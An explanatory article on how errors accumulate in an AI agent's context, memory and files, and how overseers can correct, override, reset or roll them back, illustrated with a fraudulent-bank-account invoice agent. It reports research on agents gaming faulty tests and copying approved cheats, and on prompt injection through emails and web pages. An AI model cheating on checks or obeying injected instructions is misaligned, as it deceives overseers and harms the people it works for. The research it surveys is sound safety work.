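# Resetting, rolling back and overriding the accumulated state of AI models and agents

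## What makes up the state of a deployed model or agent?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, using numerical parameters (its weights) that a developer has set by training. As people use a chatbot, its conversation grows longer. An AI agent, which is a model running in a loop with tools such as a mailbox, a browser or a command line, also writes notes, changes files and sends messages. The accumulated state of the system is everything that has built up during use and can still affect what the system does next.

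Errors also accumulate in the state of a deployed model or agent, and someone has to remove them or stop them from taking effect. This may be the provider that runs the model, the operator that builds a product on it, or the user who types to it. The *overseer* is whichever of them is responsible for the system and allowed to correct it. What an overseer can do depends on where the state is stored and who can access it.

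### How one response comes about

A model answers from two things only: its weights and its *context*, meaning all the text and other input that it receives for that one response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the model as a stateless function. Given a context $x$, it yields a probability distribution over continuations, $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y$ for the text to come. The model builds $y$ one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

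$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_i p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Software then draws each token from the distribution, so the same question can get different answers. A model that keeps nothing between calls depends on its past only through what someone puts back into $x$. If two different histories produce the same $x$, the distribution over answers is also the same.

This relies on fixed weights, which is a fair description of current products. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives the example of a user praising a model during a chat, which leaves its weights unchanged, though the provider can swap in a newer model. Researchers are working on exceptions. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, comments on a paper of the same name by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, whose model adjusts some of its own weights to repair faults in a broken version of itself.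 The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes continual learning more generally, in which training and deployment become one process. In such a system, an error could end up in the weights, where nobody can look it up and delete it.

The *harness* is the software that assembles $x$. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses the word for all the code that runs between model calls. If the model's output contains a request to open an email, the harness fetches the email, adds its text to the context and calls the model again. It repeats this process until the model produces a final answer. It may also shorten the history, or read and write stored notes.

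According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the operator by default sends the full conversation with every request, and may include model replies that the operator wrote. The model has no separate record of the conversation to compare these with, so if the operator edits an earlier reply, the next response can draw only on the edited version.

The context also has an order. In OpenAI's guide to caching, it starts with a hidden message from the provider, then the tool definitions, the operator's instructions and the conversation. The operator's standing instructions are called the *system prompt* and are meant to take priority over what the user types.

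### Where the past sits

The context is the most direct store, and the operator cannot read all of it. Besides the provider's hidden message, it can contain the model's earlier reasoning, which OpenAI returns to the operator in encrypted form by default. Anthropic requires operators to send reasoning blocks back unaltered while a tool call is in progress. An operator searching a transcript for a particular bank account could miss it in the reasoning, even though they would find it in the messages.

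The *KV cache* stores intermediate results, called keys and values, that a model calculates for each token in its context and uses to refer back to that token when it processes later ones. Recalculating them for a long conversation at every turn is slow and expensive, so the provider keeps them. OpenAI explains that a later request can reuse them only up to the first token that differs from the earlier text, and the model must process everything from that token on again. The cache contains no information beyond the text it came from, and the provider can always rebuild it from that text.

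Operators have little direct control over the prompt cache. OpenAI may hold cached keys and values for up to 24 hours. Anthropic's *prompt caching* page gives a minimum lifetime of five minutes or one hour, after which the company deletes the cache soon but not immediately. Neither company offers a way to clear it manually. This is mostly harmless because cached results are reused only on an exact match, so a request that leaves out an email cannot reuse the part of the cache calculated from it. This protection fails if a server carries cached results forward after the harness has dropped the text, which Shah and Kathrotia list as one way a recovery can be incomplete.

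*Session history* is the full record of one conversation or run, and it exists outside the context. In a short chat, the two have the same content. They differ once a conversation outgrows the context and the harness uses *compaction*, which replaces the older part with a shorter summary. The original messages then survive only if someone stored them. *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's description of its hosted agent service, describes the session as a log to which the harness can add events and from which it can fetch old ones. Providers may also hold copies. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days unless the operator switches this off, but items attached to a stored conversation are exempt from the 30-day limit. In Anthropic's trial version of server-side conversations, a thread expires five minutes after its last request.

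*Persistent memory* consists of facts, summaries and notes that outlast the session and that the harness puts back into later contexts. *Memorix* (2026) distinguishes three ways they enter the context: the harness loads rule files in full before the agent starts, the agent opens ordinary files when it needs them, and a system retrieves fragments that resemble the current query. A false rule therefore takes effect immediately and in every session, while a false fragment can have no effect for months until somebody asks a similar question.

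Agents also leave files and running programs behind. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured ten agent applications and found that the working memory of an agent's sandbox, the closed-off environment in which it runs code, reached 28 gigabytes for a single session. Real sessions often sat idle for minutes or hours between steps with all of this in place. An agent may also hand a task to another agent, along with some of its own information, and the second agent then has its own context and perhaps its own memory. Finally, the changes an agent makes to outside systems, such as banks, mailboxes and remote databases, remain in those systems.

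*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, argues that "memory" is too narrow a word for an agent's state, which also includes permissions, credentials, lists of open tasks and conditions that trigger an action. For example, an approval given in January is part of the state if it still authorises a payment in June.

### An invoice agent and a false bank account

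Suppose a company uses an agent to read its mail, keep notes on its suppliers and pay their invoices. A fraudster posing as one supplier, Brandt Packaging, emails the company to announce a new bank account. The agent reads the email, updates its note on Brandt and the supplier spreadsheet, tells a second agent, which forecasts the company's cash flow, about the change, and pays the next invoice into the new account. Three weeks later, Brandt calls to ask for its money.

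By then the false account number has spread to nearly every kind of store. Here the company is the operator, and a clerk in its accounts department is the user.

| Place | Who can read it | Who can change it | What it holds of the false account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider | Provider, by training | Nothing |
| Context | Provider; operator, apart from hidden and encrypted parts; clerk, as far as the screen shows it | Operator, through the harness; clerk and agent, by adding text; provider, for its own instructions | The email, the agent's remarks about it, perhaps a summary of both |
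| KV cache | Provider | Provider; everyone else only by sending different text | Keys and values calculated from that text |
| Session history | Operator; provider, if it stores a copy; usually the clerk | Whoever hosts the record; the agent can add to it | The whole exchange |
| Persistent memory | Operator and agent; in many products the user | The same | The note on Brandt |
| Files and running programs | Operator and agent | The same | The spreadsheet, and a payment script that loaded it |
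| Other agents | Whoever operates them | Whoever operates them; the invoice agent, by sending messages | The forecasting agent's context and notes |
| Outside world | The bank, the mail service, recipients of messages | Those same parties; the agent, through new actions | The email in the mailbox, the payee entry at the bank, the payment |

No single party controls all of the state. The company can rewrite its spreadsheet but can't discard cached results. The provider can discard them, but it has no authority to change the spreadsheet. The clerk may be the first to hear of the fraud but can often do little more than type messages.

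The agent's ability to alter its own files and memory poses a separate problem, so Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to keep active approvals and the audit log in a store that the agent cannot modify. Anthropic's hosted service similarly keeps access tokens out of reach of the sandbox where the agent's code runs, so instructions in a malicious email cannot cause the agent to reveal them.

### Why overseers want to intervene

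Brandt's telephone call is typical in that the error was discovered long after it had entered. By then, filtering incoming text doesn't help, because the error is already in stored records. Ding and colleagues point out that a months-old summary can even take precedence over fresh evidence because the retrieval system ranks it higher. The false account also came from an attacker, and such input can affect what an agent does elsewhere. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the instructions hidden there, and later recalled them on other websites.

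An agent's behaviour can also drift without a false fact or an attacker, as it stores preferences and habits. For instance, it may take a procedure that worked once and reuse it in a situation where it no longer fits. After an incident, someone also has to find out what happened, which is hard even with logs. According to Shah and Kathrotia, the best of three early methods identified the responsible step in 14.2% of cases on one benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems. Investigation also conflicts with the other motives, because an overseer who deletes everything that mentions the false account also deletes the evidence of how it got there.

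*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of enterprises in which 79% of respondents had reversed an action by an agent and 42% reported losing revenue because of agent failures.

### What an overseer can do

The mildest remedy is *correction*, which means telling the model in the same conversation that something is wrong. The clerk types that the new account is fraudulent and gives the right one. This adds to the context but removes nothing, so the email and the agent's earlier remarks treating it as genuine are still there. Whether the agent pays the right account from now on depends on how the model weighs the correction against that earlier text.

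An *override* keeps the accumulated context in place but makes a higher-ranking instruction prevail over it. The company could add an instruction to the system prompt that Brandt's invoices be paid only to the old account. It could do this without restarting the conversation, because Anthropic's interface accepts new system instructions partway through, with the same authority as those at the top.

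With a *reset*, the company discards the accumulated context, including the email and the remarks about it, and starts again from the system prompt. But the note on Brandt is stored outside the context, so when the next invoice arrives, the harness will fetch the note and put the false account back into the context.

*Rollback* returns the agent to a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of chosen parts of its state, say from the evening before the email came. How much this repairs depends on the recovery boundary, which separates the state that the checkpoint restores from the state it leaves unchanged. If the checkpoint covers files but not memory, rollback corrects the spreadsheet but leaves the wrong note in place. Rollback also discards three weeks of good work inside the boundary, including any correct notes on other suppliers if the checkpoint covers memory.

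*Deletion* is more selective. The company removes the note on Brandt and keeps the rest. To delete the note thoroughly, the company must also find everything the agent derived from it, such as a monthly summary or the forecasting agent's copy. This requires *provenance*, a record of which earlier items a stored item was made from. Ding and colleagues treat recoverability as a property of each item of state, and ask whether an overseer can roll back the item, what the agent derived from it, and the decisions it affected.

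None of these operations affects the money. That requires *compensation*, a new action that offsets one that cannot be undone. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) makes the same distinction between rollback, for the agent's own state, and compensation, for effects already committed in external systems. The company can ask the bank to recall the transfer. If the fraudster has emptied the account, the company can only pay Brandt a second time and try to recover the loss elsewhere.

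### State guarantees and behavioural guarantees

Suppose the company's engineers report that they have fixed the problem. They could be giving a *state guarantee*, meaning that specified data have been deleted or restored to an earlier version. In this case, the false account would no longer appear in the note or the spreadsheet, and both would match the copies from before the fraud. Anyone with access can check this by searching the files or comparing them with the saved copies.

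Or they could mean that the agent will now act as if the email had never arrived, which is a *behavioural guarantee*. It compares the repaired agent with a hypothetical agent that went through the same three weeks without the email. If $x'$ is the context that the harness assembles after the repair and $x^*$ is the context it would have assembled for the hypothetical agent, the guarantee requires $p_\theta(y \mid x')$ to be close to $p_\theta(y \mid x^*)$ for every future invoice.

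Because the model is stateless, the one sure way to get from the first guarantee to the second is to make $x'$ and $x^*$ identical. The distributions are then identical too, provided that the weights are the same and the cache matches the text. But a state guarantee covers only the stores listed in it, whereas $x'$ can draw on all of them. For example, a summary might still say that Brandt recently changed banks and that the agent has confirmed the change. A search for the account number would miss this line, which doesn't contain it, but the line could still make the agent readier to accept the next fraudulent email. As Wu and colleagues put it, "Correct rollback does not imply secure recovery." A system can restore every recorded item faithfully and still resume from a combination of old and new state that never existed before.

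An agent can also behave safely while its state is still corrupted. If the payment tool pays only accounts on a list kept by the finance department, no money will reach the false account number, even if it remains in a dozen places. The company should not always want the agent to act as if the email had never come, because an agent restored perfectly to the evening before would be just as likely to believe the same email the next morning.

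## Can a model be corrected from inside the conversation?

When Brandt Packaging calls about its missing money, the clerk's quickest remedy is to type a correction into the open conversation, which takes one message and no access to the harness. The older text about the false account stays in the context, so the correction works only if that text no longer has much effect on the next answer.

Researchers have measured this effect by putting errors into a model's context and comparing its answers with those it gives from a clean context. The experiments differ in whether anyone tells the model about the error, and how firmly.

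### A wrong solution in view

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (*Contextual Drag*, 2026) tested 11 models on eight tasks: four sets of competition mathematics, two sets of exam questions, a test of reading computer code and a number puzzle. They first had open-weight models, which anyone can download, attempt the problems with nothing else in the context. For each task, they kept only the problems that the three best of these models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and collected those three models' wrong solutions. They then gave each of the 11 models a problem either alone or with one or two of the wrong solutions, presented as drafts. They told the model to check each draft step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and then write a full solution. Every model attempted every problem 16 times.

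Accuracy usually fell when a wrong draft was present. The researchers call this effect *contextual drag* and put the typical loss at 10 to 20 percentage points. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 21 problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. The last column is from a further experiment, in which the researchers also told the model in the prompt that the draft was wrong.

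| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | One draft, labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.2 | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 | Not tested |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 49.1 | 40.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 24.7 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 41.4 | 42.9 |

A single wrong draft cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, by almost two thirds. Gemini 3 Pro, Google's strongest model in the study, never lost more than four percentage points on any of the four mathematics sets. Some of those sets were very small. The one from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) had 10 problems, and Gemini's drop from 98.8% to 95.0% on it amounts to six answers out of 160.

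The result for Gemini 3 Pro may also make strong models look slightly better than they are, because the drafts came from weaker ones. A model may find it easier to spot a mistake it would never have made than one of its own. The study tested the three proprietary models only on mathematics, because of cost, so it doesn't show how they would do on the exam questions, where the open-weight models' scores fell more. For example, Qwen3-32B's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 57.6% to 34.2% with one wrong draft and to 23.3% with two.

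Drag can also compound. When the researchers repeatedly gave GPT-OSS-20B its own previous answer as the draft, its accuracy gradually declined. Taking a majority vote among the same model's independent attempts improved accuracy.

To find out what the models took from the drafts, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers using basic arithmetic to make 24. Any solution can be drawn as a tree. For the numbers 1, 2, 5 and 6, the solution (6 − 2) × (5 + 1) has multiplication at the top, subtraction and addition below it, and the numbers at the ends of the branches. The *tree edit distance* between two expressions is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one tree into the other. The wrong attempt (6 + 2) × (5 + 1) is at distance 1 from the solution because only one operation differs.

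When models wrote a solution with a wrong draft in view, the result was on average closer to that draft than solutions they wrote without one. The prompt allowed the models to reuse sound ideas from the draft, but the gap remained when the researchers removed that permission. This suggests that the models kept to the draft's structure even while writing what looked like a new solution, although a solution can resemble a wrong draft and still be correct.

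### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

The last column of the table covers the version of the test closest to what the clerk does. Its prompt included several warnings, in capital letters, that the draft's final answer was incorrect, and an instruction not to copy that answer. Six open-weight models were tested on this version.

The label helped some models a good deal. Nemotron-32B, a reasoning model from Nvidia, recovered most of what it had lost. GPT-OSS-20B recovered little, and GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the label than without it. On MMLU-Redux, a broad test of knowledge, five of the six models beat their clean-context scores. Qwen3-32B got 70.6% with no draft, 40.5% with an unlabelled wrong draft and 80.5% with a labelled one. Part of the gain may come from the multiple-choice format, because knowing that one option is wrong makes the question easier. But GPQA is also multiple-choice,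 and all six models stayed below their clean-context scores on it. In the Game of 24, solutions written after a labelled draft were still closer to that draft than solutions written in a clean context were.

Cheng and colleagues then looked at answers in which the model had correctly declared the draft incorrect. In these cases, Nemotron-32B did better on the 2024 AIME problems than with no draft (93.3% against 83.8%). GPT-OSS-20B reached only 28.5%, against 51.9% from a clean context. This comparison favours the models, because it leaves out every answer in which they did not flag the error.

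So an overseer can't take a model's agreement as proof that a correction has worked. An agent may agree that the new Brandt account is fraudulent and still keep reasoning as if Brandt had changed banks. Checking the next payment would give the clerk better evidence.

The clerk can supply the old account number, whereas the researchers' prompt labelled an answer as wrong without giving the right one. Copying a number is much easier than solving a competition problem again, so these figures probably overstate the risk for a plain factual correction. They are more relevant to a plan, a diagnosis or a piece of code, where the model has to work out the replacement itself.

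### Why thinking helps in one experiment and not in another

An earlier study seems to contradict these results. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a very simple task. The context contained a dictionary $D$ that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At each turn $t$ the user named one or more words $k_{t,1}, \dots, k_{t,K}$, and the model had to update a running total:

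$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} D[k_{t,i}]$$

If a model gets each step right with a constant probability $p$, its chance of completing $t$ steps without error is $p^t$. At $p = 0.99$, that chance falls to one half after about 69 steps. The models did worse than this because their accuracy per step also fell as the conversation went on.

Such a decline could come from the long context or from the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen proportion were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Large models that answered without reasoning first, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at that turn when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell steadily as the proportion of errors rose. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. Larger models handled long contexts better than smaller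 ones, but they were no better at handling their own errors.

The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even if every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, may have weakened its tendency to continue whatever pattern the context contains. The software also removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the context, so the model may handle each turn more independently. The reasoning the researchers inspected never referred to earlier answers.

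All 11 models in the contextual drag study also reasoned before answering, and two of them were Qwen3 models. Both results can hold because the errors were of different kinds. In the adding task, an old error is just a number, and the model can ignore its past answers because the dictionary and all the words are still in the context. A draft in the drag study is a complete argument about the problem the model has to solve, and the prompt tells the model to go through it. That instruction explains only part of the drag. When Cheng and colleagues removed it, GPT-OSS-120B rose from 48.5% to 53.0% on the tournament problems, still well short of 61.0%. Thinking therefore seems to protect a model much better from errors it can ignore than from reasoning it has to examine.

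The invoice agent is often in the second position. To decide where to send a payment, it has to read the parts of the conversation about Brandt's account, including its own earlier reasons for accepting the change.

Sinha and colleagues told models in the adding task to recheck their previous total at every turn, but this didn't solve the problem either. It helped Google's Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the recheck.

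### When nobody points out the error

Often the user doesn't notice a mistake, so the model makes it again before anyone objects. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ten models by placing wrong answers in the context, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier replies, without any correction from the user. On 43 spatial reasoning problems, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by an average of 39% after a wrong suggestion from the user and 37% after their own wrong replies. In coding, the average falls were 45% and 36%.

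These losses are much larger than those of the strongest models in the contextual drag study. In that study, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost at most five points on three of the mathematics sets and none on the fourth when it saw one wrong draft. The prompts may account for some of the difference, since Cheng and colleagues told the models to look for mistakes, whereas Nam and colleagues just asked the question again. Nam and colleagues also limited how long Gemini could think.

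Repeating the mistake reduced performance further. Across three small open-weight models, one earlier mistake reduced performance by 10 to 42%, depending on the subject, and five reduced it by 24 to 62%. When a model answered a GPQA question wrongly, its answer would match the planted one about a third of the time by chance, because each question has three wrong options. After ten repetitions, it matched between 75% and 99% of the time in the seven small models tested. Whether a model could reliably solve a problem on its own was a poor predictor of whether it would still solve it after seeing the wrong answer.

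A clerk who finds the false account after three weeks is therefore in a worse position to correct it than one who objects at once, because by then the agent may have restated the account number in a dozen messages. Nam and colleagues measured the influence that a late objection would have to overcome, but they didn't test how well such an objection works.

They did find that training can reduce this pull. Models trained on practice problems with planted errors kept far more of their accuracy in a misleading context than models with ordinary training. But these models did not reliably get better at correcting their own failed attempts over several turns, which is closer to what the clerk needs.

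*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen et al., 2026) looked for the same problem in real conversations, in which users do object. GPT-5.2 wrote new responses to the users' messages in 150 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. Claude Haiku 4.5 then searched these responses for *context pollution*, meaning errors or habits carried over from earlier replies, and found it in 104 of 729 responses (14.3%), across 59 of the conversations.

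The most common form, which the researchers call *intent override*, accounted for 39 cases. The model keeps to the content or style of an earlier reply even though the user has tried to correct it or has given new details. Another 30 cases involved code. In one example, a user received a program for one method of analysing data and then asked for a different method, but the model carried over a setting that belonged only to the first.

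Huang and colleagues then replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, left the user's messages unchanged, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. This removed the pollution from all 96 affected responses in the three most common categories. That isn't very surprising, since a model can't carry over an error from a reply that is no longer there, but it rules out context length as the cause. The model also stopped overriding the user's instructions in the 39 cases of intent override once the old replies were gone.

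Models may give extra weight to their own earlier words. In one of these trials, GPT-5.2 apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies, as if it had written that text itself. Nam and colleagues found that models reversed their usual position on controversial questions in 28% of responses when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier reply, compared with 18% when it came from the user.

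### From wrong answers to wrong aims

An agent can also pick up a wrong aim from its context. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to favour environmentally friendly companies. The researchers measured drift at each step $t$ by where the money was:

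$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5 \cdot \frac{B^{(t)}_{\text{system}} - B^{(t)}_{\text{misaligned}}}{B^{(t)}_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $B_{\text{system}}$ is the amount invested in shares that serve the goal in the system prompt, and $B_{\text{misaligned}}$ is the amount invested in shares that work against it. A score of 0 means perfect adherence, and 1 means that all the money is in shares that work against the goal.

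An older model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted under the pressure. All the newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1, stayed at or near zero drift for 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Although the system prompt still stated the right goal, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude generally recognised the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

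In a harder version, the goal changed partway through the run, and only GPT-5.1 returned to zero every time. The other models bought the right shares with new money but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. An agent that accepts a correction may similarly apply it to future invoices but leave the false account in the spreadsheet, unless the clerk also asks it to undo its earlier work.

The effect depended heavily on the setting. In a second simulation, in which agents ordered the queue of an emergency room, most of the newer models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. Menon and colleagues think this may be because the task was simpler. No one in these experiments told the agent that the earlier decisions were mistakes, so it had only its original instructions to go by. The next section covers how well such instructions hold up against a long history.

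Experiments from November 2026 do include explicit rejection and use more recent models. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty and every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete as specified, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

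Agents in teams could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. When the record showed a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. Vaid then tried several ways of marking the cheat as wrong:

- A line below the entry said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalised. Copying fell from 96% to 68%.
- An AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record, 59 (34%) cheated anyway.
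- An honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. If the record didn't say whether the cheat had passed, 20% of agents cheated after the warning. If the record called it accepted, 82% did.

Vaid offers two explanations. The word "accepted" may act as permission, which would explain why the labels mattered so much. The record also contains working code that passes an otherwise impossible test. Rejection withdraws the permission but leaves the code in view. The same warning also had a much larger effect before the system had approved the cheat than afterwards.

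The differences between models were as large as those between remedies. In all 84 trials where Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. In one experiment, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra, another OpenAI model. These rankings may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites Hu and colleagues (2026), who found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

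These results come from one kind of task with one kind of flaw, but they show that at least one capable model of late 2026 can read a record containing both an action and an explicit statement that it was wrong, and then take the same action.

### Long runs in real use

Developers have reported similar trouble outside controlled experiments. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a very long run in which the model played a Pokémon video game with its goals and a summary of its progress in the context. At one point the model wrongly concluded that it had to bring a thirsty guard a special tea, which is the solution in later remakes but doesn't exist in the original version it was playing. Google uses the term "context poisoning" for false information about the game getting into many parts of the context at once, and says that this "can often take a very long time to undo".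 The model then pursued impossible goals and adopted odd strategies, such as deliberately letting all its Pokémon faint so that the game would send it back to an earlier place.

The false belief lasted because the context held several copies of it. If the model dropped it from one place, it could read it again in another. Wrong drafts hardly affected Google's later Gemini 3 Pro in the contextual drag study. This suggests progress, although one or two drafts of a mathematics problem are a much milder test than a summary the model rereads at every step.

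OpenAI reported a different kind of weakening in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published that August after a teenager's suicide had led to a lawsuit. According to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, the post conceded that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. Since the weights stay fixed during a chat, the weakening has to come from the accumulated text.

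OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes later updates that help the model notice risk that emerges gradually over a conversation. In tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time*. An overseer can't tell from these figures how often the model still fails.

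In July 2026 OpenAI reported that an internal model, built to work on its own for very long periods, had shown unwanted behaviour that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model rather than relying on corrections inside its conversations. It then wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring.

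### Correcting or starting afresh

Some of these studies also tested removing the wrong material from the context, and Vaid's results allow the most direct comparison. Agents first worked on a problem with an accepted cheat in view, then received a second problem with an empty record. When the conversation continued, 70% of them cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of agents who had never seen a cheat. When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Ending the conversation thus removed most of the effect.

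In the adding task, Sinha and colleagues got a similar benefit by keeping only the most recent turns in the context, which left fewer old errors in it. This suits a running total, where only the last value matters, but it would suit the invoice agent less well because an instruction from the first day may still apply.

Huang and colleagues found that responses got substantially worse when the model saw only the user's latest message, although 36.4% of messages in their sample made sense on their own. Smaller cuts did little harm. Models often did as well or better when one-sentence summaries replaced their earlier replies, and keeping only the last exchange was often enough. In the contextual drag study, correct drafts in the context generally raised accuracy a lot, so a model that starts afresh also loses that help.

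Cheng and colleagues tried to keep a draft's sound steps and discard its errors. In one method, the model wrote a general strategy without seeing the draft, then used it to pick out the sound steps. This raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on GPQA from 16.9% to 43.7%, close to its clean-context score of 47.0%, but at least doubled the computation required. They also trained the same model to start again from scratch whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it reached with no draft, and it made less use of correct drafts.

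Whether an overseer should correct a model in place or start a new conversation depends on what the model has built on the error. Correcting in place is reasonable when the mistake is a single fact, the right value is known and someone checks the next action. Strong reasoning models will often handle this well. If the model has reasoned from the error, repeated it or seen it approved, the evidence favours starting a new conversation with a correct statement of the task. An operator who controls the conversation history can also remove the model's mistaken replies and keep what the user said.

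Even a successful correction does not guarantee the model's behaviour, because the old text is still in the context. A new conversation can come closer to a guarantee if someone corrects the stored note on Brandt first.

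## Does the system prompt override what has accumulated?

An override, such as a new line in the system prompt restricting Brandt's payments to the old account, has the company's authority, while the clerk's correction has only a user's. The override works only if the model gives that line priority over the fraudulent email and the agent's own remarks about it.

### Where the ranking comes from

Developers call the intended order of precedence the *instruction hierarchy*. Eric Wallace and colleagues introduced it in 2024, together with a way of training models to follow it. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the original order as system message, user message, tool output. OpenAI has since added a rank for developers between the first two, so on its models the company's line about Brandt would be a developer message, one step below OpenAI's own rules. Kariyappa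 and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, treat the conversation history as a separate rank:

$$\text{system} \succ \text{user} \succ \text{history} \succ \text{tool output}$$

The fraudster's email ranks lowest here because the agent fetched it with a tool. The agent's own remarks about the email rank just above it.

OpenAI sets out the behaviour it wants from its models in a public document, the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level, and that in a conflict the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. A few hard rules bind operators and users alike, but many other policies are defaults that a user can change, for example by asking the model for a roast. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for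 a refusal or a safer answer. In the policy text that Guo and colleagues gave to a monitoring model, the later of two instructions of equal rank takes precedence. By that rule, a line the company adds today replaces an older one that contradicts it.

Anthropic relies less on ranks. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) names a few things Claude should never do, but mostly describes factors for the model to weigh in reaching "holistic judgments". The company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, lists three "principals" whose wishes the model has to balance: Anthropic, operators and users.

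Both documents describe behaviour that the developers try to train. The model receives all messages as one sequence of tokens, with markers that show who sent each part. No step in the model's calculation shuts out an email that contradicts the system prompt, whereas an operating system refuses to open a file for a user without permission. The model has only learned to give more weight to some parts of the sequence, and researchers have to test how reliably it does so.

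### Which instructions should apply

Kariyappa and Suh define the correct outcome formally. For a context $C$, let $I(C)$ be the set of all instructions in it, each with the rank $\ell$ of the message it came from. The *active* instructions are those that remain after removing every instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranking one:

$$A(C) = I(C) \setminus \{\, i \in I(C) : \text{some } j \in I(C) \text{ has } \ell_j \succ \ell_i \text{ and conflicts with } i \,\}$$

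Whether a message contains an instruction depends on the task. If the clerk asks the agent to summarise the morning's mail, the fraudster's email is just material for the summary, but if the clerk asks it to deal with the mail, the same email becomes a request for action.

Suppose the company has added its line and the clerk now types "Pay this week's invoices".

| Source | Rank | Instruction | Active? |
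|---|---|---|---|
| Company's new line | System | Pay Brandt only into the old account | Yes |
| Clerk's message | User | Pay this week's invoices | Yes |
| Agent's earlier remark | History | Pay Brandt into the new account in future | No |
| Fraudster's email | Tool output | Use the new account from now on | No |

Without the company's line, the answer would be less clear. The clerk's message doesn't mention accounts, so it doesn't openly contradict the email. Kariyappa and Suh also count it as a conflict when an action goes beyond what a higher-ranking party has authorised, but a model could reasonably treat using the supplier's latest bank details as part of paying the supplier. The hierarchy protects reliably only once someone with enough authority has addressed the issue.

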